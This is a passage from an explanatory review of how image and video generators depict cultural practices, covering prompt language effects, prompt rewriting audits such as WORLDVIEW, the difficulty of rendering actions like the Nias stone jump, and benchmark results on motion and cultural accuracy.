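Someone who knows a practice by its local name may well write the whole prompt in the local language. *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) proposes a test of whether a generator has the same concept in that language and in English. The pictures made from a name should resemble each other, resemble the pictures made from its English translation, and match the English word. Random pictures fail the first condition, and consistent pictures of the wrong thing should fail the other two.

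Changing the language can even override the culture that the prompt names. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, had native speakers translate prompts such as "A photo of a German person" into 13 languages besides English. They covered 171 national and cultural identities and used seven generators. Their score compares each picture's numerical description $e$ with two averages:

$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\text{sem}_c, e) - \cos(\text{sur}_l, e)$$

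The first average, $\text{sem}_c$, covers all pictures meant to show identity $c$, regardless of the prompt's language. The second, $\text{sur}_l$, covers all pictures from prompts in language $l$, regardless of the identity requested. A negative score means, for example, that a picture of a German requested in Korean looks more like other pictures requested in Korean than like other pictures of Germans.

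Six of the seven generators had negative averages, down to -0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. AltDiffusion averaged 0.05, but it too followed the prompt language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not part of its explicit training. Holtermann and colleagues examined the encoders of two generators layer by layer and found that the prompt language had a slight effect in most early layers and a larger one in later layers. Toker and colleagues found that uncommon animals also emerge in the later layers.

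This can be true even though Shi and colleagues found that the prompt language usually had too little effect to produce a recognisable culture. A generator that can't process Amharic may produce much the same picture for every Amharic prompt, and that picture need not look Ethiopian. For example, descriptions of Kandinsky 3's pictures from Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Amharic prompts often included words such as "butterflies" and "dreamlike". In other cases, the prompt language did introduce stereotypes of its speakers. FLUX's pictures from Chinese prompts included 61.9% of the visual stereotypes of Chinese people in an existing list.

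The prompts in that study were about people, with a smaller check on houses, so they do not show how a generator treats a dance's name in its original language. LingT2I, a broader benchmark from August 2026, covers ten widely used languages with 33,000 prompts and tests both the content of pictures and the lettering in them. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, reports that generators perform unequally across languages and that their output shows patterns tied to the language and its cultural context. Generators could well do worse in languages with few speakers, which many names of rare practices come from.

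In newer systems, naming the country in the prompt seems to matter more than changing the prompt's language, at least for the social values that pictures convey. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six image systems neutral scenes, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom, and assessed which values the pictures suggested, such as hierarchy or equality. Switching from English to Chinese left the prevailing values the same in every system. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States changed the pictures more, though mostly in degree. Three of the six systems, HiDream-O1, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4.0, ran with tools that expand or rewrite the prompt, so their encoders may not have received the original Chinese wording.

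## Prompt rewriting before the image is made

When a language model expands or translates the prompt before the text encoder receives it, a cultural error can enter before any drawing starts.

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* gives an example from DALL·E 3, which the company formerly offered through its Azure cloud service. The language model rewrote a prompt for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, adding a sunset, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. A short prompt leaves most of the picture undecided, so the language model fills the gaps with whatever it associates with the place. Microsoft says the rewriting is meant to produce better and more varied pictures and to reduce requests for disallowed content.

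Video generators can also have a prompt-rewriting step. According to Google's *Turn the prompt rewriter off*, the rewriter for its video model Veo adds camera movements and sound effects. It could therefore also choose the wrong sounds for a ceremony.

People who use these systems through a website usually can't see the rewritten prompt, but developers often can. Microsoft returned it with every DALL·E 3 picture and offered no way to turn rewriting off. Imagen 4 also rewrites prompts by default, according to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*. Developers can turn this off, though Google warns that the pictures may get worse, and they receive the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide that covers the newer GPT Image 2.5, describes automatic rewriting when a language model calls the image generator as a tool, and developers can read the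 rewritten prompt in that case too.

### The WORLDVIEW audit

Most studies of cultural bias examine only the finished image, which doesn't show whether an error came from the rewriter or the image generator. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines the rewritten text. Its benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", with 20 from each of 14 areas of life, including housing, policing and religion.

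Each scene has one English version that names no place and 31 versions that each name a place and are written in a language used there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. These 31 versions cover 15 languages, and some places appear in more than one language. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian. The 280 scenes therefore make $280 + 280 \times 31 = 8{,}960$ prompts.

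Urman and colleagues ran the prompts through DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They had planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 it began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt. For GPT-Image-1.5, they chose a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, as the rewriter, and a larger one might have behaved differently. At least two of the three systems have since reached their retirement dates. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* set DALL·E 3's shutdown for May 12, 2026, and Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave August 17, 2026 as the earliest date for Imagen.

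The first of the audit's two scores, contextual markedness, measures how far naming a place moves the rewritten text away from the version with no place. A small language model converts each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers $e$ that represents its meaning. For scene $p$, system $m$ and context $c$, with $\varnothing$ standing for no place,

$$\text{CMS}(p,m,c) = 1 - \cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\, e(p,m,c)\big)$$

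Suppose each list had only two numbers. Let the rewritten "lawyer" be $(1, 0)$, the American lawyer $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the Finnish one $(0.6, 0.8)$. As vectors, these all have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers. It is 0.8 for the American lawyer and 0.6 for the Finnish one, which gives markedness scores of 0.2 and 0.4.

A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a Finnish street should look different from a generic one. The second score, cultural flattening, measures whether a system keeps inserting the same few words for a place, regardless of the topic. It covers only the words that the rewriter added, leaving out place names and filler. Each word gets a weight that is high if it is frequent for one context and rare for the others. The score is the average of two fractions:

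$$\text{CFS} = \frac{\text{prevalence} + \text{spread}}{2}$$

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary whose weight is above a cutoff, set so that a quarter of all the system's weights exceed it. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words. Here are two invented countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Different words added | 200 | 200 |
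| Words above the cutoff | 40 | 60 |
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Prompts with a top-ten word | 238 of 280 | 112 of 280 |
| Spread | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Flattening | 0.525 | 0.35 |

Country B gets more distinctive words, but the rewriter uses them only where they fit. Country A gets a few stock words almost everywhere.

Urman and colleagues argue that flattening requires both fractions to be high, and they present the ordinary average as a way to penalise lopsided pairs, but it doesn't do this very well. The square root of the product would penalise imbalance more. Here it gives 0.41 and 0.35, which closes most of the gap. The choice matters for the results because the contexts with the highest scores are lopsided in this way.

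### Snow, pyramids and papel picado

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3. Markedness was nearly as high for Middle Eastern and North African contexts.

Some of this gap may come from language, because the American prompts were in English, like the prompts that named no place, while the Finnish ones were translated. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 returned all their rewritten prompts in English. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% in other languages, and the researchers translated these back before comparing them. Even the American scores probably include some noise, because a language model rarely rewrites the same prompt the same way twice.

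Countries ranked differently on flattening. Finland scored 0.55 with Swedish prompts in GPT-Image-1.5, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in each of its three languages. Only 15 to 22% of the words added for these Swiss and Nordic contexts were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77 to 96% of the prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. China had more distinctive words than Switzerland, but the systems mostly used them only in prompts where they were relevant. These results don't divide simply between Western and non-Western countries.

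The words themselves are easier to judge than the scores. These are the five most distinctive for each country, with variants of the same word merged:

| Country (prompt language) | DALL·E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, koshary, palm, felucca, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque |
| Mexico (Spanish) | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel picado, tacos | papel picado, mariachi, colonial, talavera, tacos | papel picado, talavera, mural, tacos, colonial |
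| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | desert, abaya, thobe, dune, shemagh | ghutra, thobe, abaya, desert, palm | arab, desert, thobe, palm, ghutra |
| Finland (Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake | nordic, snow, winter, pine, northern |

A galabeya is a long robe, a felucca is a Nile sailing boat, and koshary is a dish of rice, lentils, and pasta. Papel picado is cut-paper decoration, and talavera is glazed pottery. The thobe and abaya are Saudi robes, and the ghutra and shemagh are headscarves.

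Urman and colleagues interpret the lists as stereotypes, which is convincing for Egypt and Finland. When the prompt asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, DALL·E 3's rewriter described the person running beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. For an Australian opposition politician, it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. But many Saudi men wear a thobe every day, so "thobe" is often accurate. GPT-Image-1.5's words for Mexico are also less of a caricature than DALL·E 3's, with no "sombrero" or "mariachi" in the top ten. The researchers judged what was stereotypical themselves, without asking panels of people from each country.

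Rewriting can also cause blending. The ten most distinctive words in Imagen 4's rewrites for Switzerland include "lederhosen" when the prompts are in French or Italian, although these leather shorts belong mainly to Bavaria and Austria. An image generator that followed such a rewrite perfectly would still draw the wrong clothes.

### Whether rewriting causes the stereotypes

Depending on the system, an average of 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished a country's pictures were also distinctive in its rewritten prompts. This overlap doesn't show what the image generator would have drawn from the original prompt. The text and pictures could both be stereotyped because the prompt rewriter and the image generator learned from similar material.

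To find out, Urman and colleagues took the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites of them. They gave both sets to a fast version of SDXL and to FLUX.2, two image generators that don't rewrite prompts, with all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described each image, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

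Mean flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. These figures are on a different scale from the earlier ones. Individual values go up to 1.29, but an average of two fractions can't exceed 1, so the researchers apparently added prevalence and spread without halving the total.

| Context | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
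| Australia | 0.695 | 0.851 | 0.897 | 0.980 |
| India | 0.987 | 1.020 | 1.010 | 1.030 |
| United Kingdom | 0.715 | 0.956 | 0.850 | 1.290 |
| United States | 0.588 | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.636 |

The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the total rise in SDXL and four-fifths of it in FLUX.2. With rewritten prompts, the word "jack", from the Union Jack flag, appeared in the descriptions of 39.8% of FLUX.2's British pictures, up from 11.7%, and "desert" appeared in those of 14.3% of its Australian pictures, up from none. These comparisons are the most convincing part of the test because only the prompt changed.

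Rewriting changed the pictures of India less because the image generators already had their own stereotypes of the country. They drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns drawn on the ground). Rewriting also partly replaced signs of poverty with tourist imagery. Unpaved ground appeared in 6.7% of the descriptions of SDXL's Indian pictures with the original prompts and in none with the rewritten ones.

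Markedness also rose in every case, though not significantly for India in SDXL. The largest median rise in FLUX.2 was for the United States, which had the fewest stereotyped words, so some of the increase probably comes from longer prompts adding any kind of detail.

The researchers added a case study of Switzerland because none of the four contexts was among the most flattened. They compared pictures from prompts in German, French or Italian, from English prompts ending "in Switzerland", and from rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting made the pictures very different from those whose prompts named no place, and introduced items such as fondue and lederhosen. Language and rewriting together had only a slightly larger effect than rewriting alone. Nobody has run the same test for Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia, where the inserted words look most stereotyped.

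WORLDVIEW also provides little evidence about named practices. One of its 14 areas is holidays and celebrations, but the prompts describe general scenes, and none of its contexts is in Southeast Asia. A rewriter could greatly improve a prompt for *fahombo* if its language model had learned about the jump, because it could replace the obscure name with a run-up, a stepping stone and a leap. Some researchers deliberately use rewriting this way as a correction. A language model that hadn't learned the word might drop it and describe villagers in ornate dress. A study of 206 nationalities, covered with the other still-image results, gives some reason to worry about this, because it found a rewriter inserting the word "traditional".

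### More variety in the prompts than in the pictures

Liu, Janowicz and Karimi reported a seemingly contrary result at the AGILE geography conference in June 2026. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, they found more geographic diversity in rewritten prompts than in the pictures made from them.

The researchers sent one request, for an image of Vienna, 30 times to each of several OpenAI systems. Two of these rewrote the prompt: DALL·E 3, and GPT-4o working with GPT Image 1 or its smaller version, GPT Image 1 Mini. The researchers recorded the first landmark in each rewritten prompt and the landmark in the foreground of each picture. St. Stephen's Cathedral came first in 18 of each system's 30 rewritten prompts. It was in the foreground of 22 of DALL·E 3's pictures and 21 of GPT-4o's.

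Liu and colleagues measured diversity with the Hill number, which ecologists use for counting species. If $p_i$ is the share of landmark $i$, one version of it is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$D$ is 5 when five landmarks are equally common and 1 when there is only one landmark. Calculated from the published lists, excluding cases with no identifiable landmark, $D$ is about 2.3 for GPT-4o's prompts and 2.0 for its pictures. For DALL·E 3, the values are about 1.8 and 1.5.

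The prompts scored as more varied than the pictures only because of the Danube. The river was the first landmark in six of GPT-4o's prompts and seven of DALL·E 3's, but it was never the main landmark in a picture. A prompt can open with the river as the setting, but a picture tends to put a building in front of it. Without the Danube, GPT-4o's prompts score about 1.6 and DALL·E 3's about 1.1, both lower than the pictures. GPT-4o's pictures show six main landmarks and its prompts five, so its prompts were more varied only in how evenly they were spread among the landmarks.

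The result is compatible with the WORLDVIEW findings, even if it holds for other cities. Urman and colleagues compared rewritten prompts across places and topics, and pictures made with and without rewriting, whereas Liu and colleagues compared the rewritten prompt with the picture that followed. A rewriter can reduce Vienna to a handful of sights, and the image generator can then favour the most famous one even more.

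Rewriting might even add variety in some cases. The cathedral was in the foreground of 21 out of 30 pictures when GPT-4o rewrote the prompt, compared with 29 when GPT Image 1 was used without rewriting. But the count was only 19 for GPT Image 1 Mini without rewriting, and either generator could have made GPT-4o's pictures, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the prompts.

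## Why actions are harder to depict than objects

Even if a prompt rewriter described the Nias stone jump correctly, down to the stepping stone and the bare feet, the generator would still have to draw a person in mid-leap. Unlike the stone, the jumper looks different at every moment, and a small change in the position of a foot can turn the jump into another action.

### The parts of an action

An action has four parts that a picture or clip can get wrong: the body's posture, its contact with objects or the ground, its relation to other people, and the order of events. Hulu, Dlis and colleagues, in *The "Fahombo Batu" High Jump Training Model for Students Ages 13-15*, describe the Nias jump phase by phase because they use it to teach the high jump. The table combines their account with the rules of the jump:

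| Part | What the Nias jump demands | An error that spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | The jumper takes off from the toes of one foot and lands on both feet | He springs with both feet together |
| Contact | He pushes against the stepping stone and never touches the tall one | His foot rests on the tall stone |
| Relation to others | One trained young man jumps while others watch | Several people jump at once |
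| Order in time | Run, push, flight, landing | He rises before he reaches the stepping stone |

Depicting contact leaves very little room for error. In a picture 1,000 pixels high that covers four metres of the scene, a foot that clears the stone by two centimetres is five pixels away from it, so an error of five pixels can turn a successful jump into a failed one.

The relation between people matters less in the Nias jump, because the jumper acts alone, but he still has to be old enough. Boys start training at about 7 to 12 with ropes and low stacks of stones, according to Seasia, so a picture of a small child clearing the full-size stone would be wrong. In the Ethiopian shoulder greeting, the relation between the two people matters most. The picture fails if their shoulders don't meet, even if both people have a natural posture.

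A video also has to get the timing right. Pratiwi and Kuswanto use the jump to teach momentum and impulse, and the physics is strict. Once the jumper's foot leaves the stepping stone, nothing he does can change the path of his centre of mass. To raise it by a height $h$, he needs an upward speed of

$$v = \sqrt{2gh}, \qquad g = 9.81 \text{ m/s}^2$$

A rise of one metre is a rough estimate for this stone. It requires 4.4 metres per second, and he reaches the top after 0.45 seconds, or 11 frames at 24 frames a second. A jumper who kept rising for a full second would have to go up nearly five metres, so a clip that shows a one-metre rise taking that long looks like floating. (Timing a jump from footage is hard for people too. The 1.23-second flight that Wijayanti and colleagues calculated from a single clip would need a rise of more than 1.5 metres, so it is probably too long.)

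Movement is hard to specify in words. In *DanceCrafter*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that "move the arm up" leaves out the path, speed and acceleration, and that a "leg kick" can go backwards or sideways. They instead describe each movement by body part, path through space, the direction the dancer faces, and effort, which includes how heavy or sudden the movement is. Their descriptions average 248 words for about seven seconds of dance. A web caption that only names a dance contains none of this detail, so a generator has to learn the movement from the pictures.

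### Learning movement from pixels

Training reduces a prediction error that has no specific term for elbows, constant bone length or the weight on a foot. A network may learn to represent these if that reduces the error, but it can often get a low error by learning which colours and textures usually appear together.

An image can show where an arm bends, but it shows weight and force only through their effects, such as a bent knee before a jump. Researchers at Stanford and Peking University tried to measure contact and forces from ordinary footage for *HumanScore* (2026), a test of human movement in generated videos, but dropped these measures because the estimates were unreliable. If specialised software can't reliably recover forces from real video, a generator has little chance of learning them exactly from the same kind of material.

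Video generators nevertheless learn a good deal about movement. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (November 2026) compares body movements extracted from generated videos with the output of Kimodo, a model built specifically to generate human motion. The movements taken from video won 58.5% of the comparisons for matching the text and 56.9% for naturalness. These margins are modest, and the examples include generic sequences such as turning and then waving, but the results are good evidence that a model can learn plausible human movement without an explicit skeleton.

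### Actions in still images

Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, used complaints from users to draw up a list of 27 ways in which image generators fail. They wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each kind of failure. Five models made a picture for every prompt, and people marked each picture as right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for seven of the 27 categories:

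| Category | FLUX | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3 Medium | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of objects | 93.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 40.0 |
| Human action | 72.4 | 69.0 | 27.6 | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Action and motion | 52.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Human anatomy in movement | 79.3 | 48.3 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 24.1 |
| Limbs and torso | 53.3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Physics | 43.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
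| Number of objects | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium put the right colours on the right objects in 96.7% of the pictures, but it got none of the action-and-motion prompts right. A person hitting a sand-covered drum was also hard to depict, because the sand should fly up. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5 got this right, yet its picture had the lowest CLIPScore of the five.

The difficult categories in the table seem to be those that require several details to be right together, as most actions do. The table doesn't show a simple divide between easy objects and hard actions. Every model failed at counting, which involves no movement, and FLUX did better on people in movement than on limbs and torsos in general, a category that includes close-ups of hands. The prompts also differ in difficulty. One action-and-motion prompt asks for three pictures of a cartwheel in the right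 order, whereas one for human action asks for a single handstand on a beach.

Each category has so few prompts that one picture shifts a result by three or four percentage points. The five models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### Why video training can favour appearance

A small calculation shows how training on video can neglect the crucial moment of an action. Take an invented five-second clip of the stone jump with 120 frames. The push from the stepping stone lasts 5 frames, and the jumper's legs cover 2% of each frame. If the model gets the legs completely wrong during the push, with a squared error of 1 for each affected pixel, the average error over the whole clip is

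$$\frac{5}{120} \times 0.02 \times 1 \approx 0.0008$$

A barely visible tint that shifts the colour of every pixel by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an average squared error of $0.03^2 = 0.0009$. This is about the same as the error from a missing take-off, so training would penalise the two about equally. Real systems work on compressed video, but they average the error in much the same way.

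Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJAM*, tested how much a video model relies on frame order. They added noise to 35,000 training videos and measured the prediction error of DiT-4B, a research model at Meta, then shuffled each video's frames and measured the error again. Shuffling should greatly increase the error if the model relies on frame order, but the error hardly changed for the first 60 of the 100 generation steps. A separate check indicated that those steps determine the broad movement in the finished video.

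Heavy noise hides much of the difference between an ordered and a shuffled clip, so the small change in error is not entirely the model's fault. But Chefer and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained the model further to predict both the video and its optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each point moves between frames. If $u^x$ and $u^d$ are the predictions for appearance and movement, and $v^x$ and $v^d$ the correct values, the new training error is

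$$L = \lVert u^x - v^x \rVert^2 + \lVert u^d - v^d \rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes a wrong movement even when it changes few colours. The predicted movement also steers the video during generation. Raters preferred the resulting movement to the original DiT-4B's in 82.0% of comparisons, and the figure for the larger DiT-30B was 72.7%. Switching off the movement prediction during generation removed most of the benefit, since raters chose the full system over that version 80.2% of the time.

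The extra training used only videos from the model's original training set, so the gain didn't come from new footage. A lack of examples also can't explain all the original errors, since DiT-30B generated a jogger who kept stepping with the same leg even though jogging was well represented in its training data. The training objective was probably part of the problem, at least in these two models from early 2025.

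### Do gymnastics and dance still fail?

Early video generators were known for producing cartwheels with extra limbs. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested video generators on 197 actions, most of them sports and other physical activities. Raters scored whether each video matched its prompt and, without seeing the prompt, whether it followed everyday physics. The best model, Wan2.1-14B, did well on both in 32.6% of its videos overall and in 22% of those showing 60 harder actions, including the backflip and the pole vault. A low score on those 60 was likely because another generator, CogVideoX-5B, had already failed them.

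*PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses four months later across 12 models, including Sora-Turbo, Kling 1.6 and Wanx-2.1. The prompts ranged from simple motion and optics to the movement of people and animals. A video passed only if it showed the right objects and event and met every physical requirement listed for its prompt. Pika 2.0, the best proprietary model, passed 26.2% of the time.

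Both tests are better evidence about sports and falling objects than about cultural practices. Bansal and colleagues excluded actions with little movement, such as playing an instrument, and the same rule would exclude many rituals and greetings.

*HumanScore* concentrates on the body. It covers 51 movements, each in a gentle and an intense version, and 13 models, mostly from 2025. Software reconstructs the person's skeleton from the video and checks for extra limbs, bones that change length, impossible joint angles, body parts that pass through each other, excessive speed and jerky motion. Five of these six checks use the formula

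$$\text{score} = 100\,(1 - 0.5f - 0.3s - 0.2p)$$

Here $f$ is the share of frames with a fault, $s$ is the fault's average severity, and $p$ is the longest unbroken run of faulty frames as a share of the clip. Suppose an elbow bends too far in 24 of 120 frames, with a severity of 0.5 and a longest run of 12 frames. The score is $100(1 - 0.10 - 0.15 - 0.02) = 73$.

Real footage averaged 96.2. Seedance 1.0 Pro fast came closest with 92.6. Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro scored 90.8, Veo 3.1 fast 86.8, and Sora 2 81.7. Scores fell as the movements got harder. Wan 2.6 produced an abrupt drop during gymnastic tumbling, and Pika 2.2 still duplicated limbs in a cartwheel. A familiar dance could look much better. In one of the paper's opening examples, readers try to tell a generated ballet clip from a real one.

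These averages probably overstate the models' ability, because *HumanScore* excluded movements that consistently failed from its final list. It also doesn't check whether the person performs the requested action, so a smooth, anatomically correct walk would score well even if the prompt had asked for a folk dance.

Newer models have improved on fast movement. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) contains the developer's own ratings of motion quality from 1 to 5:

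| Type of scene | Seedance 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense sports | 2.00 | 3.79 | 2.86 | 2.43 | 2.21 |
| Fine hand movements | 2.36 | 3.71 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.57 |
| Coordinated groups | 2.57 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 2.33 | 2.57 |
| Holidays and festivals | 2.71 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 3.00 | 2.69 |

Seedance 1.5 scored 2.00 for intense sports, one of its lowest marks, and the new version scored 3.79. The sports score for following the prompt rose less, from 2.71 to 3.21, so some of the better-looking movement was still not the movement requested. Coordinated groups and festivals are now among the new version's weakest categories, which is a bad sign for group dances and ceremonies. However, the developer has an interest in these results, and the percentages it publishes imply only about a dozen clips for each of its 30 categories.

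In October 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, measured physical quantities directly where they could, for example by tracking an object and checking whether its momentum is conserved. They contrast this with VBench-2.0, an earlier benchmark that covers physics and the human body but relies mainly on a vision-language judge for its physics questions. These are some of their scores for videos made from text alone, out of 100:

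| Model | Following the prompt | Behaviour and common sense | Movement and persistence | Mechanics and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 43.7 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 53.6 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 79.3 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 30.0 |

Seedance 2.5 followed prompts far better than Wan2.1, but its score for mechanics was only about five points higher. A score of 30 corresponds to roughly 2.2 on the underlying five-point scale, not to 30% of videos passing, and the researchers set the scale's thresholds by hand. The lack of progress in mechanics is therefore more informative than the gap between mechanics scores and the other scores.

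Some models from late 2025 still failed at gymnastics, and depictions of intense sports improved markedly in early 2026. Chen and colleagues give no separate scores for gymnastics or dance, so their results don't show whether Seedance 2.5 has fixed the problems with either. Dances from less familiar cultures are even harder to depict. *CultureVidBench* tests actions of that kind, and its ratings are given with the other video results.

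### When the action is also rare

Unfamiliar actions are hard to depict because they involve movement and have few labelled examples. If a collection contains 100 photographs captioned *fahombo*, and eight camera angles are enough to cover the appearance of the stone, there are about 12 photographs for each angle. The jump also has four phases to cover, which makes $8 \times 4 = 32$ combinations of angle and phase, with about three photographs for each. Photographers usually wait for the moment in mid-air, so the collection may have no picture of the take-off.

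The model then has to get the take-off from other actions. If the encoded prompt conveys only "young man leaping over an obstacle", it might match 100 clips of stone jumping and 50,000 of hurdling and the high jump. Stone jumping would then contribute about 0.2% of the average that the model predicts in the first, noisiest steps. Those steps would establish a familiar movement, and later steps would add Nias clothes and village houses. This hypothesis would explain why the setting can be right when the action is wrong.

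A generator can also do better by borrowing from other actions. Many sports involve running and leaping, so it could assemble much of the stone jump from those movements if the prompt described it well. A dance whose basic posture appears in nothing else would be harder to assemble this way. The combined effect of rarity and movement might therefore vary between practices.

A comparison of familiar and unfamiliar subjects, both still and moving, would separate the two difficulties. The jump itself supplies an example for each combination:

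| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A high-jump bar. Hayes and colleagues: FLUX got object colours right in 93.3% of pictures | An athlete's high jump. Bansal and colleagues: the best model succeeded in 32.6% of videos |
| **Unfamiliar** | The Nias jumping stone. Rege and colleagues: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 2.53 out of 5 on mostly static cultural items | The Nias jump. Malakouti and colleagues tested cultural activities in images, and Han and colleagues tested them in video |

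All four cells of the table have some measurements, but the models, prompts and scales differ too much to compare the cells. None of these studies varies both familiarity and movement. ByteDance Seed comes closest, because it rated festivals and sports on one scale, with the same models. But many festivals are familiar, and a festival scene may be hard to depict because of its crowds or fireworks. Both categories involve movement, so the ratings don't cover the static half of the table.

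A proper test would use the same models and the same scale for all four cells. Suppose familiar objects scored 90, familiar actions 60 and unfamiliar objects 60. If the two difficulties simply added up, unfamiliar actions would score

$$60 + 60 - 90 = 30$$

A score of 10 would mean that rarity harms depictions of actions more than depictions of objects, while a score of 50 would mean that generators can partly make up for missing examples by reusing familiar movements. The judges would need to know both the high jump and the Nias jump, since someone who knew only the high jump might accept a young man in a black waistcoat landing on his back as correct.

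## Test results for still images

Researchers first tested cultural accuracy mainly on objects, because dishes and monuments are easy to list and to compare with photographs. Most tests devoted to practices came later. Each test has its own scale, so scores from different tests aren't directly comparable.

### Food, landmarks and clothing

*Beyond Aesthetics*, by Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, introduced CUBE, an early large benchmark of this kind, in 2024. The researchers wrote 1,000 prompts for dishes, landmarks and art (including clothing) from eight countries. They made pictures with Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, and people from each country rated the pictures of their own culture. The table below shows how well they thought the pictures from Imagen 2, generally the better of the two models, matched the item named, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column averages the other three.

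| Country | Cuisine | Landmarks | Art | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| United States | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| India | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Turkey | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Brazil | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Nigeria | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Kannen and colleagues conclude that the models did worse on the Global South, which is true of Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria. But India scored higher than Italy, and Japan scored about the same as Brazil. The test items were also popular, chosen partly by their number of Google search results, so rarer items would probably have scored lower.

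Raters scored realism separately from how well an image matched its prompt, and the two scores could differ widely. A picture of sushi got the highest score for matching the prompt and the lowest for realism, because the fish looked like glossy plastic.

*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on buildings, clothing and food from ten countries. Its benchmark, CultDiff, has 50 items in each category for each country. Three people from each country took part. For each item they rated, they saw three real photographs and one picture generated by a randomly chosen model. Pictures of American and British items by FLUX, one of the three models, matched their descriptions best. The lowest average ratings, out of 5, were 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing.

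The researchers classed South Korea and China as overrepresented based on the Asia Power Index, which ranks countries by their power in the region. Yet China scored lowest for overall similarity in all three categories with Stable Diffusion XL. The difference between overrepresented and underrepresented countries was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few raters.

### What the prompt states and what it leaves out

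A prompt for a cultural practice usually mentions only part of what belongs in the picture. For example, "A bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" mentions the couple and the vows but not the sacred fire or the priest, which people who know such weddings expect to see.

In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) measured how well generated pictures met both stated and unstated expectations. Their 983 prompts cover greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in ten countries, including Chile, Poland, Iran and Japan. A language model wrote the prompts from Cultural Atlas, an educational website about customs, and the researchers kept only those that at least two of three people from the country approved. Four models produced 3,637 pictures. Three people from the relevant country then rated how well each picture matched its prompt as 1 (complete),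 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). If they gave less than 1, they said whether the picture failed to meet stated expectations, unstated ones or both.

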